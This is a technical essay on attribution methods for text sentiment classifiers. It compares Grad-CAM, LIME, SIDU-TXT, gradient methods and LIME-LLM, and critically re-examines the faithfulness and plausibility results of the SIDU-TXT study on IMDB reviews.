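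Gradients of image classifiers are noisy too. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) traces the noise to sharp transitions in networks that use ReLU. It argues that methods such as Grad-CAM produce smoother but less faithful explanations because they replace the network with a simpler substitute.

### Grad-CAM on a row of words

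Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed their method for image CNNs. They chose the last convolutional layer because it detects complex patterns but still records where they occur, which later layers do not. The method carries over to text with one dimension instead of two. Let A_i^k be the response of filter k at position i, let m be the number of positions, and let y be the predicted class's score before the sigmoid or softmax. Grad-CAM first gives each filter a weight, its average gradient over all positions:

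α_k = (1/m) Σ_i ∂y/∂A_i^k

It then adds up the weighted feature maps at each position and sets negative totals to zero:

L_i = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_i^k)

Grad-CAM's ReLU removes evidence against the predicted class. This suits photographs, where regions with negative scores probably belong to other objects, and Selvaraju and colleagues found that objects were harder to locate without the ReLU. In a film review, however, the opposing evidence is part of the argument. If a classifier calls "Wonderful cast, but overlong" positive, Grad-CAM ideally gives "overlong" a zero, the same score as "but", whereas LIME and gradient times input would give "overlong" a negative score.

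Losing the sign also affects deletion and insertion scores. A good deletion ranking puts opposing words after neutral ones, because removing an opposing word raises the predicted class's probability while removing a neutral word barely changes it. Grad-CAM scores both zero, so their order depends on how the software breaks ties. Omitting the ReLU would fix this, but the result would no longer be standard Grad-CAM.

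Filters that span several words spread a word's score to its neighbours, which the classifier may not be using. With five-word windows, a word in the middle of a review belongs to five windows, which together cover nine words. Suppose "superb" triggers a filter equally strongly in all five, and each word's score is the sum over the windows that contain it. "Superb" then gets five shares, the words next to it four each, and so on down to one each for the words four places away. If the filter responds only when "superb" is in the first slot, all five words in that window get the same score. Assigning each window's score to its middle word instead would give the score to a word two places after "superb".

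### What pooling does to the scores

Whether Grad-CAM describes a CNN correctly depends on the pooling that follows the filters. Under global average pooling, each feature map becomes its average, s_k = (1/m) Σ_i A_i^k. Raising the response at any position by a small amount raises the average by 1/m of that amount, so the gradient is the same everywhere:

∂y/∂A_i^k = (1/m) ∂y/∂s_k

Averaging identical gradients loses no information. Before the ReLU, the scores of all positions add up to Σ_k (∂y/∂s_k) s_k. If the output is a weighted sum of the averages, y = b + Σ_k w_k s_k, this total is exactly y − b, so Grad-CAM divides all of the output except the constant b among the positions. If a non-linear layer follows the averages, as it may in a CNN like that of Jahromi and colleagues, the division is only a first-order approximation. In both cases Grad-CAM is gradient times input, applied to the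 feature maps instead of the embeddings, with negative scores set to zero.

Under max pooling, the gradient is zero everywhere except at the position with the highest response. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the whole map and multiplies every response by that average. It therefore gives credit to every position where the filter is active, including those that pooling discarded.

The table shows both kinds of pooling applied to the same two feature maps. One filter detects praise and the other detects criticism, with output weights of 1 and −1 respectively. The last two columns show each response multiplied by its own gradient, which gives its exact contribution to the output.

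| Position | Praise filter | Criticism filter | Grad-CAM before ReLU, either pooling | Contribution with average pooling | Contribution with max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Total | | | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2 |

Grad-CAM returns the same scores for both networks, although position 3 has no effect on the output of the second. This is an error if the explanation is supposed to show what produced the output, but the scores could still help in a deletion test. When position 1 is deleted, position 3 takes its place, and the output falls from 2 to 1 instead of to −2. Grad-CAM ranks position 3 second, while the exact contributions do not distinguish it from the empty position 4.

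In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) identified the averaging step as a source of error in image networks. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each response by its own gradient, as in the last two columns of the table. They prove that the two methods agree if average pooling and one linear layer follow the last convolution. In a comparison of 250 pairs of image explanations, crowd workers found Grad-CAM's highlights larger and more focused on the object for most kinds of object. The averaging thus seems to have made the explanations more plausible but less faithful. *Grad-CAM++* (2017) describes a related effect, in which patterns that occur in few places fade from the explanation. That should not happen in a text CNN with one round of max pooling, because the pooling keeps only one position for each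 filter.

### Grad-CAM-Text

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, adapted Grad-CAM to CNNs with max pooling. Their version, Grad-CAM-Text, starts from the pooled value v_k of each filter and computes

E_k = max(∂y/∂v_k, 0) × v_k

A word's score is the sum of E_k over all filters whose winning window contains the word. The method then presents the highest-scoring windows that do not overlap. Since only winning windows count, position 3 in the table would score zero. The method also discards negative evidence separately for each filter, whereas Grad-CAM adds up the positive and negative evidence at each position before discarding negative totals. Replacing the maximum in the formula with a minimum gives the evidence against the prediction, which ordinary Grad-CAM discards.

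Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni compared nine explanation methods, including LIME with 5,000 samples, on Amazon product reviews and abstracts of scientific papers. Their CNN had 150 filters with windows of two, three and four words. People completed three tasks, each using 100 texts from each collection, half of them misclassified. Answers were scored from −1 to 1, with confident correct answers scoring highest.

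In the first task, participants saw highlights from a good and a poor classifier and picked the more reasonable one. On Amazon reviews, Grad-CAM-Text scored 0.07 and LIME −0.02, neither significantly different from the 0.02 of random highlights. In the second task, participants saw only the top three fragments and guessed the class. LIME scored 0.69 and Grad-CAM-Text 0.65, which was not a significant difference, while random words scored 0.06 and random phrases 0.12. On the abstracts, LIME scored 0.70 and Grad-CAM-Text 0.53. In the third task, participants guessed the true class of texts the classifier was unsure about, and both methods scored close to zero on Amazon reviews.

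The second task mainly tests plausibility, because fragments that sound positive will make people guess "positive" whether or not the classifier used them. The misclassified reviews are more informative, because an explanation scored well on them only if it led participants to the classifier's wrong answer. Grad-CAM-Text scored 0.66 on these reviews and LIME scored 0.64, so both evidently find text that favours the prediction even when the review as a whole points the other way. In one lukewarm review of kitchen tongs, which the CNN narrowly and correctly classified as positive, LIME's evidence included "comfortably" and Grad-CAM-Text's included "comfortably in my hand". The reviewer had written that the handles "didn't fit comfortably in my hand". The CNN may well have counted the phrase as praise, since a four-word window that starts at "comfortably" does not contain the negation.

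### Grad-CAM without convolutions

Grad-CAM has no obvious definition for BERT because BERT has no convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues say Grad-CAM can visualise any activation in a deep network, which suggests treating each of the 768 dimensions of BERT's token vectors as a feature map with one value per token. The result then depends heavily on which layer is used.

The last layer is a poor choice for Grad-CAM because a BERT classifier typically uses only that layer's vector for a special classification token at the start of the text. The final vectors of the words do not affect the output, so their gradients are zero. Grad-CAM would still average the gradient over all tokens and score the words using vectors the classifier never used. This is an extreme form of the max-pooling problem. HiResCAM's multiplication would give every word a score of zero.

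In earlier layers the gradient does reach the words, but each word's vector already contains information from the others, so a score describes the position more than the word there. Scoring the embeddings avoids this, but averaging their gradients across words discards differences that gradient times input preserves. Token vectors also contain negative numbers, unlike feature maps after a ReLU. A negative weight times a negative value gives a positive score, so a positive score no longer means that the network detected a pattern in favour of the class. Results for Grad-CAM on BERT are therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers name the layer, and results from CNNs are of little help in interpreting them.

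### LIME and the gradient on the same attention model

For one simple transformer, Lopardo and colleagues derived formulas for both LIME and the gradient. The model has a single layer of attention and a linear output, and they trained it on IMDB reviews. With one attention head, the output can be written as

f = Σ_t α_t c_t

where c_t is the evidence that token t supplies, positive or negative, and α_t is its attention weight. The weights are positive and add up to one, so f is a weighted average of the evidence, and the model classifies a review as positive if f is above zero. A softmax computes the weights from raw attention scores a_t, which measure how well each token matches what the classification token is looking for. Taking the dot product of their gradient formula with the embedding gives

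gradient times input = α_t c_t + a_t α_t (c_t − f)

The first term is what the token adds to the output at its current attention weight. The second arises because changing the embedding also changes how much attention the token receives. If f = 1 and the word "pleasant" has α = 0.10, c = 0.4 and a = 2, the first term is 0.04 and the second is −0.12, so this mildly positive word scores −0.08. The second term is negative because more attention to "pleasant" reduces the attention on words with stronger evidence, which lowers the average.

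The other reductions discard more information. In the gradient vector, the part that corresponds to the first term is α_t times a vector that is the same for every token, so its mean and L2 norm are the attention weight times a constant. Under either reduction, this part gives a positive word and a negative word the same score if they have equal attention. Only the dot product with the embedding distinguishes them.

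For LIME, Lopardo and colleagues assume that the software replaces removed words with an unknown-word token, u, instead of closing the gap. For long texts in which no word repeats, the score is then approximately

LIME score ≈ (3/2) × (α_t c_t − α_u c_u)

where α_u and c_u are the attention weight and the evidence that the unknown-word token would have in the same position. The factor of 3/2 is the same for all words and does not affect their ranking. Both methods share the leading term α_t c_t, but LIME measures it against the replacement. A word that contributes no more than the unknown-word token gets a score near zero. A neutral word can get a sizeable score if the unknown-word token itself carries sentiment, for instance because rare words were more common in favourable training reviews. The choice of replacement is therefore part of the explanation.

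The LIME formula leaves out how replacing a word changes the attention on other words, on the assumption that each word holds a tiny share of the total. The formula is probably less accurate when a few strong words attract most of the attention. For one review of 99 tokens, its predictions closely matched five runs of LIME. Over the whole test set, the average distance between the predicted and actual lists of scores was 0.808, which is hard to judge without knowing how large the scores were. There is no such formula for a model with several layers, and Lopardo and colleagues warn that approximation errors could build up from one layer to the next.

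### One backward pass or thousands of queries

Gradient saliency and gradient times input each need one forward and one backward pass per review. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the total is equivalent to about three forward passes. Grad-CAM takes slightly less because its backward pass can stop at the convolutional layer. Running the classifier on LIME's 5,000 shortened copies takes as much computation as roughly 2,500 full-length forward passes, more than 800 times as much as computing a gradient. Integrated gradients with 20 to 300 steps takes the equivalent of 60 to 900 forward passes.

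The gradient methods must keep the network's intermediate values in memory until the backward pass. But they involve no random sampling, so a second run on the same classifier and review gives the same scores.

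## The SIDU-TXT study: LIME and Grad-CAM head to head on IMDB

Grad-CAM takes less computation than LIME and gives the same scores every time, but these advantages matter little if it describes the classifier less accurately. Jahromi and colleagues ran both methods on the same CNN, trained on the large IMDB collection. Their main aim was to introduce a new method, SIDU-TXT. The CNN starts from GloVe vectors, a public set of word embeddings, and uses five-word filters and average pooling. It classified 90 per cent of the test reviews correctly.

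SIDU-TXT outperformed Grad-CAM, which outperformed LIME. The study's classifier used average pooling, which suits Grad-CAM, so the study tested Grad-CAM under nearly ideal conditions for text. A different result is quite possible on a CNN with max pooling or on BERT.

### How SIDU-TXT builds an explanation

SIDU stands for "similarity difference and uniqueness". Some of the same researchers had developed it for images, and SIDU-TXT adapts it to one-dimensional feature maps. The method uses the network's filters to select groups of words, then tests how well each group reproduces the classifier's output.

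The last convolutional layer returns 128 feature maps, one per filter. SIDU-TXT turns each map into a mask with a 1 wherever the filter's response exceeds 0.5 and a 0 elsewhere. It then interpolates the mask to the length of the review and converts the result back to ones and zeros. It keeps the words under a 1 and replaces the others with an unknown-word token, which has the value 0. In an illustration by Jahromi and colleagues, one mask reduces a sentence of praise to "is interesting" and "feeling of joy and inspiration".

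The classifier then processes all 128 masked reviews. If P is its output for the intact review and P_i its output under mask i, the method computes

similarity difference: SID_i = exp(−|P − P_i| / (2σ²))

uniqueness: U_i = Σ_j |P_i − P_j|

weight: W_i = SID_i × U_i

Despite its name, the similarity difference is highest, at 1, when the remaining words alone reproduce the original output. σ controls how fast it falls as the output moves away from the original. Uniqueness is high if a mask's output differs from those of the other masks. SIDU-TXT keeps the ten masks with the highest weights, and a word's attribution score is the sum of the weights of the masks that contain it, divided by ten.

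The earlier review "Wonderful cast, but overlong" shows how this works. The classifier starts at 0.50, adds 0.40 for "wonderful" and subtracts 0.20 for "overlong", giving a score of 0.70. Suppose there are only four masks and σ is 0.5.

| Words kept | Probability of "positive" | Similarity difference | Uniqueness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful, cast | 0.90 | 0.67 | 1.2 | 0.80 |
| wonderful, overlong | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
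| but, overlong | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.2 | 0.54 |
| cast, but | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 0.54 |

If the method keeps the best two masks, "wonderful" scores 0.80, "cast" and "overlong" score 0.40 each, and "but" scores 0. "Overlong" counts against the positive prediction and "cast" has no effect on it, yet they get the same score. SIDU-TXT's weights are never negative, so it cannot mark evidence against the prediction, a limitation it shares with Grad-CAM.

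Uniqueness can also give the most weight to a mask that changes the prediction. Suppose 127 masks reproduce the original output of 0.95 and one lowers it to 0.40, which reverses the predicted sentiment. The 127 masks each have a uniqueness of only 0.55, while the outlier has a uniqueness of about 70. With σ = 0.5, the outlier's weight is 42 times that of any other mask, so the explanation would mostly show words that do not support the prediction. With σ = 0.2, the outlier would get only about an eighth of the weight of any other mask. The explanation can therefore depend heavily on σ, but Jahromi and colleagues do not give its value. They say they chose the threshold and the number of masks by experiment, to make the heatmaps readable.

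Like LIME, SIDU-TXT changes the input and runs the classifier again instead of using derivatives. It uses the filters to choose which words to keep, whereas LIME chooses them at random. One explanation takes 129 runs of the classifier, compared with 5,000 for LIME at its default setting. Unlike LIME, SIDU-TXT needs the feature maps, so it cannot explain a classifier available only through an API.

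### Insertion and deletion on 100 reviews

For the faithfulness test, Jahromi and colleagues computed insertion and deletion scores for 100 random reviews from their validation set.

| Mean score | LIME | Grad-CAM | SIDU-TXT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.4228 | 0.4308 | 0.5513 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.2431 | 0.2073 | 0.1537 |

Jahromi and colleagues attribute LIME's last place to its random perturbations, which they say made its explanations less contextually relevant, whereas SIDU-TXT takes its masks from patterns the network has learned. The experiment does not test this explanation. A test would need to change how LIME removes words and keep the rest of the method the same. LIME and Grad-CAM differ in many other ways, including whether they use the network's internals and whether their scores can be negative. SIDU-TXT's masked reviews are also broken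 text, often missing most of their words, yet it ranked first.

Grad-CAM leads LIME by 0.008 on insertion and by 0.036 on deletion. Jahromi and colleagues report only means, with no standard deviations, confidence intervals or significance tests, so readers can only estimate how much of these gaps may be due to chance. If the difference between the two methods' scores varies from review to review with a standard deviation of 0.10, the mean difference over 100 reviews has a standard error of 0.01. The insertion gap would then be less than one standard error, and the deletion gap would be 3.6 standard errors and probably real. With a standard deviation of 0.20, the deletion gap would be less than two standard errors. The fairest reading is that the methods tied on insertion and Grad-CAM probably did somewhat better on deletion.

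The size of the insertion scores is harder to explain. A classifier that gives a blank review a probability p₀ of being positive gives it 1 − p₀ of being negative. The predicted class therefore starts with an average probability of 0.50 over equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, whatever p₀ is. The average must be above 0.50 by the end of the insertion curve, because the classifier predicts the more likely class. An area of 0.42 or 0.43 means that the average fell below 0.50 in between. Adding the words that LIME and Grad-CAM ranked highest therefore made the predicted class less likely than it was for a blank review, and even a random ranking would probably do better.

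There are at least two possible explanations. The sample may have contained far more reviews of one class, and the classifier may have assigned blank text to the other. Or Jahromi and colleagues may have recorded the probability of "positive" for every review, including the negative ones. That would be a serious error, because a correct ranking of a negative review removes the negative words first, which raises the probability of "positive" and worsens the deletion score. They do not specify which class's probability they tracked, how many of the 100 reviews were positive or what the classifier returns for blank text. They also did not include a random ranking, which would have been a useful check.

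Jahromi and colleagues also do not state how many samples they used for LIME, whether they lifted its default limit of ten words, or whether it deleted words or blanked them in place. Any of these choices could change LIME's full ranking and so its result. SIDU-TXT, like Grad-CAM, can give many words a score of exactly zero, so its result may also depend on how the software breaks ties.

SIDU-TXT also had an advantage because its masks closely resemble the insertion test. Its similarity difference is high for groups of words that reproduce the prediction when everything else is blank, and the insertion score is high when the top-ranked words do the same. This may be why SIDU-TXT beats Grad-CAM by 0.12 on insertion but only 0.05 on deletion. The resemblance doesn't make its explanations wrong, since finding words that are enough for the prediction is a reasonable goal. But the researchers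 who designed the method also chose its settings and ran the comparison, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

The study has no results for gradient saliency or gradient times input, although gradient times input would have been a natural method to compare in a deletion test that sets embeddings to zero.

### Agreement with four annotators

A separate test measured plausibility on 50 short IMDB reviews. Four annotators read all 50. For each review, they labelled the sentiment as positive or negative and listed up to ten words or phrases that influenced their judgement and up to five sentences that best expressed the sentiment. Jahromi and colleagues combined the answers, counting a word or sentence if any annotator had picked it.

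For single words, the SIDU-TXT study used Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of words two sets share by the number of distinct words in the two sets combined. It repeated the calculation for score thresholds from 0 to 0.8. SIDU-TXT agreed best with the annotators at low thresholds, and agreement fell for all three methods as the threshold rose.

This measure probably favours methods that give many words high scores. According to the description, the researchers kept only the words that both the method and the annotators had selected. If so, methods were not penalised for highlighting irrelevant words, and the measure is just the share of the annotators' words that scored above the threshold. A method that gave every word in the review the maximum score would agree perfectly with the annotators. The thresholds also treat a score of 0.5 as equally strong for every method, although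 the methods' scales differ. Jahromi and colleagues acknowledge that a low threshold may let in less relevant words.

For sentences, they calculated precision, recall and F1, which is the harmonic mean of the two, and averaged each over the reviews.

| Mean over the reviews | LIME | Grad-CAM | SIDU-TXT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.289 | 0.399 | 0.570 |
| Recall | 0.387 | 0.484 | 0.515 |
| F1 | 0.287 | 0.383 | 0.504 |

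Here Grad-CAM's F1 is almost 0.10 higher than LIME's. Part of the difference probably comes from the five-word filters, which spread credit from a strong word to its neighbours. Grad-CAM and SIDU-TXT therefore tend to highlight runs of words, which cover more of a sentence, while LIME scores each word separately. Jahromi and colleagues consider highlighting whole phrases a merit because people find phrases easier to understand. That is a reasonable view of plausibility, but it doesn't show that the classifier used every word in the phrase.

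Marking the entire review may give a higher F1 than any of the three methods. If the annotators marked a share q of the text, marking everything gives a precision of q, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 2q/(1 + q), which exceeds SIDU-TXT's 0.504 when q is above 0.34. The reviews were short, and the combined marks of four people could cover up to 20 sentences in each, so the share was very likely higher than a third. In the one annotation that Jahromi and colleagues reproduce, a single participant marked four of the review's five sentences, so marking everything would give an F1 of 0.89 on that review. The three methods may still be ranked correctly, but their F1 values are not evidence that any of them finds the important sentences well.

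### The "Hobgoblins" review

That annotation belongs to a short, hostile review of the film *Hobgoblins*. The reviewer calls the film a "very cheap and badly done Gremlins rip-off" and adds that this is the best one can say about "this stinkpile". The reviewer also thinks the cast got their parts for their looks and not their acting, found the film painful to watch, and tells readers to avoid it at all costs. The participant listed "cheap", "badly done", "stinkpile", "painful" and "avoid" as the decisive words.

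Jahromi and colleagues compare the ten words each method scored highest in the review. SIDU-TXT gave its strongest scores to words such as "badly done" and "painful", also picked out "cheap", and gave weaker scores to a few irrelevant words. Grad-CAM highlighted "badly done" and "avoid this", along with some neutral words. LIME marked most of its ten words in orange, "badly" in blue and "avoid" in a paler blue. Some of the other blue words seemed unrelated to sentiment. In their discussion, Jahromi and colleagues credit SIDU-TXT with finding "cheap" when the annotators had missed it, but the participant's list includes that word.

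Jahromi and colleagues criticise LIME because its heatmap of a negative review is mostly orange, which they take as a sign of positive sentiment. Whether this is a fault depends on which class the colours refer to. They explain in their description of the method that orange words raise the classifier's confidence in its decision and blue words lower it. The decision here was presumably "negative", so a mostly orange heatmap would be expected, and the blue "badly" would be the mistake. When they discuss the example, however, they treat blue as negative sentiment and count "badly" as partly correct.

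The LIME package's defaults make the second interpretation more likely. According to its documentation, the "labels" argument sets which class LIME explains, and the default is class 1, whatever the classifier predicted. In the usual coding of IMDB, class 1 is "positive". For two-class problems, the package's displays use orange for class 1 and blue for class 0. A blue "badly" then means that the word lowered the probability of "positive", which is correct. A user who wants scores for the predicted class can request them with the "top_labels" argument or reverse all the signs.

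Some of the orange words may be noise, since ten words is a large part of such a short text and most of them cannot have mattered much. Others may accurately reflect how the classifier used them. A filter that covers five words at a time is unlikely to detect the sarcasm in "the best thing one can say", so this CNN may well have treated "best" as praise. A faithful explanation would then mark "best" as positive, even if that looks odd to a reader. The heatmap can show that LIME's explanation is less plausible than SIDU-TXT's, but showing that it is less faithful would require a test on the classifier.

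The same confusion could have affected the measurements. If LIME's scores always referred to the positive class, the decisive words in negative reviews had negative scores. In the word comparison, those words would fall below even the lowest threshold of 0, and LIME would get no credit for finding them. In the deletion test, deleting words from the highest score to the lowest would remove them last. The deletion result suggests that this did not happen, at least if the test tracked the predicted class. If the ranking had been reversed for half of the reviews, the probability in those reviews would have stayed high for most of the curve, and LIME's mean would probably have exceeded 0.40, but it was 0.2431. The comparison with the annotators offers no similar check, so LIME's weak agreement with people in this study may be partly due to reversed signs.

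Jahromi and colleagues also discuss a positive review, on which they found LIME and Grad-CAM slightly better than on *Hobgoblins*. If the scores referred to the positive class, LIME would be expected to do better here, because the two interpretations of the colours coincide on a positive review. This is weak evidence, though, since it comes from only one review and Grad-CAM also improved.

The last test used a separate CNN for Danish asylum decisions. Three experts in asylum law saw strengths and gaps in both SIDU-TXT and Grad-CAM, while LIME highlighted mostly stop words such as "the" and "of".

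### Publication and later studies

Jahromi and colleagues published the study in the *Natural Language Processing Journal* in 2024, and in the abstract they repeat the claim that SIDU-TXT outperforms LIME and Grad-CAM on film reviews. No independent group seems to have repeated the comparison since. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) mentions SIDU-TXT among related methods but does not include it in its experiments.

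*Explaining Transformers Through Similarity Difference and Uniqueness Masks*, by Parola, Jahromi and colleagues, is the closest follow-up and shares two of the original researchers. It adapted SIDU to BERT and to RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with more pre-training, and tested it on the smaller Movie Reviews set, which includes human rationales. These networks have no feature maps to make masks from, so one variant ranks tokens by how closely their final vectors resemble the classification token's. Its first mask keeps only the most similar token, and later masks gradually add the others. A second variant groups tokens by their angles to the classification token. The comparison also included SHAP, which averages a word's effect on the output over many combinations of the other words.

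Parola and colleagues measured the average score each method gave to words inside and outside the human rationales. These are their results for BERT.

| Method | Mean score inside rationales | Mean score outside rationales |
|---|---|---|
| SIDU, grouping by angle | 0.821 | 0.814 |
| SIDU, ranking by similarity | 0.735 | 0.341 |
| SHAP | 0.583 | 0.030 |
| LIME | 0.312 | 0.011 |

Grouping by angle barely distinguished the two sets of words, and Parola and colleagues call its scores essentially random. They prefer ranking by similarity because it highlights longer, more coherent passages, as people do. However, SHAP separated the two sets by 0.55, compared with 0.39 for SIDU. LIME's difference was only 0.30, but its average score was 28 times as high inside the rationales as outside, compared with about twice as high for SIDU. Judging by differences favours methods with large scores, while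 ratios favour those that leave most words near zero, as LIME does if it reports only ten. The results for RoBERTa follow the same pattern.

LIME thus looks much more selective here than it did on the CNN, although the classifier, the reviews and the measure all changed. The follow-up omits Grad-CAM and tests only plausibility, so it cannot confirm or overturn Jahromi and colleagues' faithfulness ranking.

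## Does random deletion lose context? Attempts to repair LIME

Jahromi and colleagues blame LIME's last place on the "inherent randomness" of its samples, which they say makes the explanations lose context. Random deletion can go wrong in three ways. It averages a word's effect over contexts that do not occur in the review, it gives the classifier out-of-distribution text, and it leaves sampling noise in the scores. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, makes a similar distinction between fidelity problems, where the linear model misrepresents the classifier, and stability problems, where the explanation changes from run to run. Taking more samples reduces the noise but does not fix the unrelated contexts or the out-of-distribution text.

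### What LIME makes of "not good"

Suppose the output of a classifier for a long review depends only on the phrase "not good":

f = good − 2 · good · not

Each word is coded as 1 if it is present and 0 if LIME has deleted it. "Good" alone scores 1, "not good" scores −1, and any text without "good" scores 0. "Not" has no effect except to reverse "good", so this is about the simplest case in which context matters.

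In the actual review, f is −1. Removing "good" raises it to 0, so the word's effect, measured as the output with the word minus the output without it, is −1. Removing "not" raises f to 1, so its effect is −2. The derivatives are the same, with 1 − 2 · not = −1 for "good" and −2 · good = −2 for "not".

LIME's answer depends on how often the words survive together. In a long review, the share u of words that survive in a copy is close to uniform between 0 and 1. One given word survives with probability u, two with u² and three with u³. Averaged over all values of u, these probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The wide-bandwidth formula of Mardaoui and Garreau needs the average output A on the copies that keep a particular word:

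- Among copies that keep "good", "not" survives in (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3 of cases, so A = 1 − 2 × 2/3 = −1/3.
- Among copies that keep "not", "good" survives in 2/3 of cases and the output is then −1, so A = −2/3.
- Among copies that keep some other word, "good" survives in 2/3 of cases and both words in (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2, so A = 2/3 − 2 × 1/2 = −1/3.

Nearly all the words in a long review are "other" words, so the average of A over all words is about −1/3. A word's LIME score is three times the difference between its A and this average, so "good" scores 3 × (−1/3 + 1/3) = 0 and "not" scores 3 × (−2/3 + 1/3) = −1.

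The zero arises because "good" lowers the output by 1 when "not" is present and raises it by 1 when "not" is gone, and the two effects cancel. The whole linear model that LIME fits here is 1/3 − not:

| Words left from the phrase | Share of copies | Classifier's output | LIME's linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, good | 1/3 | −1 | −2/3 |
| good | 1/6 | 1 | 1/3 |
| not | 1/6 | 0 | −2/3 |
| neither | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

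The model is wrong in every row and accounts for only about 53 per cent of the variation in the output. A user who checked R² would at least see that the fit is poor.

A narrower bandwidth gives more weight to copies of the review with few words deleted. These copies usually keep both "not" and "good", so the scores move closer to the words' effects in the actual review.

| Method | "good" | "not" |
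|---|---|---|
| Deleting only that word from the review | −1 | −2 |
| Derivative at the actual review | −1 | −2 |
| LIME, bandwidth 0.10 | −0.6 | −1.6 |
| LIME, bandwidth 0.25 (default) | −0.27 | −1.27 |
| LIME, very wide bandwidth | 0 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0 | −1 |

LIME's scores measure a word's average effect across reduced versions of the review, not the effect of deleting only that word, so a difference between the two does not make LIME wrong. LIME's wide-bandwidth scores add up to −1, which matches the size of the change when the whole phrase is removed, whereas the single-word effects add up to −3. LIME's scores would also do better in a deletion test. Once "not" is gone, "good" is praise, and deleting it next would make the negative verdict more likely again, so a ranking that puts "good" lower does better. However, a zero for "good" is misleading for someone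 who wants to know whether the classifier handled the negation correctly, because it looks as if the classifier did not use the word.

The loss of context here comes from averaging, not randomness. Integrated gradients gives the same scores as wide-bandwidth LIME without deleting anything at random. It scales both words up together, so the score for "good" is the average of 1 − 2t for t from 0 to 1, which is 0. LIME would also give 0 and −1 if it ran the classifier on every possible copy instead of a random sample.

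LIME's sampling treats "not" and "good" as unrelated. *Regional Explanations* (2026) lists this disregard for dependence between features among LIME's general limitations. One repair is to delete larger units. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) runs LIME on whole sentences, because deleting single tokens breaks the syntax. That work explains text from language models, but the same approach applies to reviews. "Not" and "good" would always be deleted together, and a review with 400 distinct words might have only 40 sentences to score. However, the explanation would no longer show which words in a sentence mattered.

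### Text the classifier never saw in training

A classifier trained on complete reviews has not been trained on fragments, so critics usually worry that its output might change because the text is strange rather than because information is missing. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reject this argument for a single trained classifier, since the change in the words clearly caused the change in output. They object instead that the training data never determined how the classifier should respond to such text, so its responses depend on accidents such as the random starting weights. In their example, a BERT model is trained to classify single words, and an explanation replaces the word with a mask token. The explanation then compares the output for each word with the output for a lone mask,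 which could be almost anything because a lone mask never occurred in training.

This does not make LIME unfaithful in the strict sense, because its samples record how this particular classifier responds to fragments, including any accidental responses. But two classifiers that agree on every complete review could respond differently to fragments and so get different explanations. Readers who expect the scores to reflect what the classifier learned from its training data would be misled.

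Hase and colleagues propose adding a copy of each training text that keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the tokens, with the same label. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average and made the classifiers much more robust to missing words. It is an easy fix for anyone who trains their own classifier, but it doesn't help explain an existing one, because the explanation would describe the retrained classifier instead.

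In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) measured how much LIME's samples reduce a classifier's accuracy. They used BERT and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of single sentences from film reviews averaging about 20 tokens. The classifier labelled 87.83 per cent of the intact sentences correctly. Deleting one word lowered accuracy by 3.52 points, while LIME's samples lowered it by 16.38. Only part of the larger drop can come from the strangeness of the text, because a sentence that has lost its only sentiment word no longer shows the reviewer's opinion, however fluent it is.

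### Fluent rewrites instead of deletions

Mihaila and colleagues designed LIME-LLM, published in January 2026, to avoid broken text. The method chooses which words of a text to keep, and a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, replaces only the rest. Each choice of words yields one rewrite, and 20 rewrites are enough for an explanation. The language model is told to preserve the predicted label in half of the rewrites and to push the text towards a different label in the other half. Because language models tend to replace "terrible" with "poor", the instructions for these label-changing rewrites forbid synonyms for important words. LIME-LLM then fits a linear model, as LIME does, but weights each rewrite by a combination of shared words and similarity in meaning.

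The test used BERT classifiers and 50 texts from each of three datasets: SST-2, the two-class version of SST; HateXplain, a collection of hateful and offensive posts; and CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical. The classifier had labelled all of these texts correctly. Mihaila and colleagues compared the scores with words that human annotators had marked. Their main measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one, so random scores would average 0.5. They also report the area under the precision-recall curve. The baselines included LLiMe, an earlier method in which a language model paraphrases the text freely.

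| Method | ROC-AUC on SST-2 | Precision-recall area on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.425 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.483 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.455 |
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.366 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.299 |

LIME-LLM clearly beats LIME on both measures. Its ROC-AUC lead over integrated gradients is small for a test on 50 sentences, and integrated gradients does better on the precision-recall curve. The lead also depends on the language model, since LIME-LLM's ROC-AUC is only 0.578 with GPT-4.1. Fluency alone does not seem to explain the improvement over LIME, because LLiMe's paraphrases are also fluent but did worse than LIME's fragments on film reviews. Mihaila and colleagues attribute this to LLiMe paraphrasing too freely, which changes several things at once, so the linear model cannot separate their effects.

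All of these numbers measure plausibility. LIME-LLM has an advantage on that measure because its language model is given the target label and the method preferentially masks strong sentiment words when trying to change the label. The samples therefore concentrate on the words that a good reader would consider decisive. In the earlier example, where the classifier treats "black and white" as praise, a language model asked to make the review negative would replace "wonderful" but might leave "black and white" in every rewrite. The linear model would then be unable to give the phrase any credit, even though the classifier relied on it.

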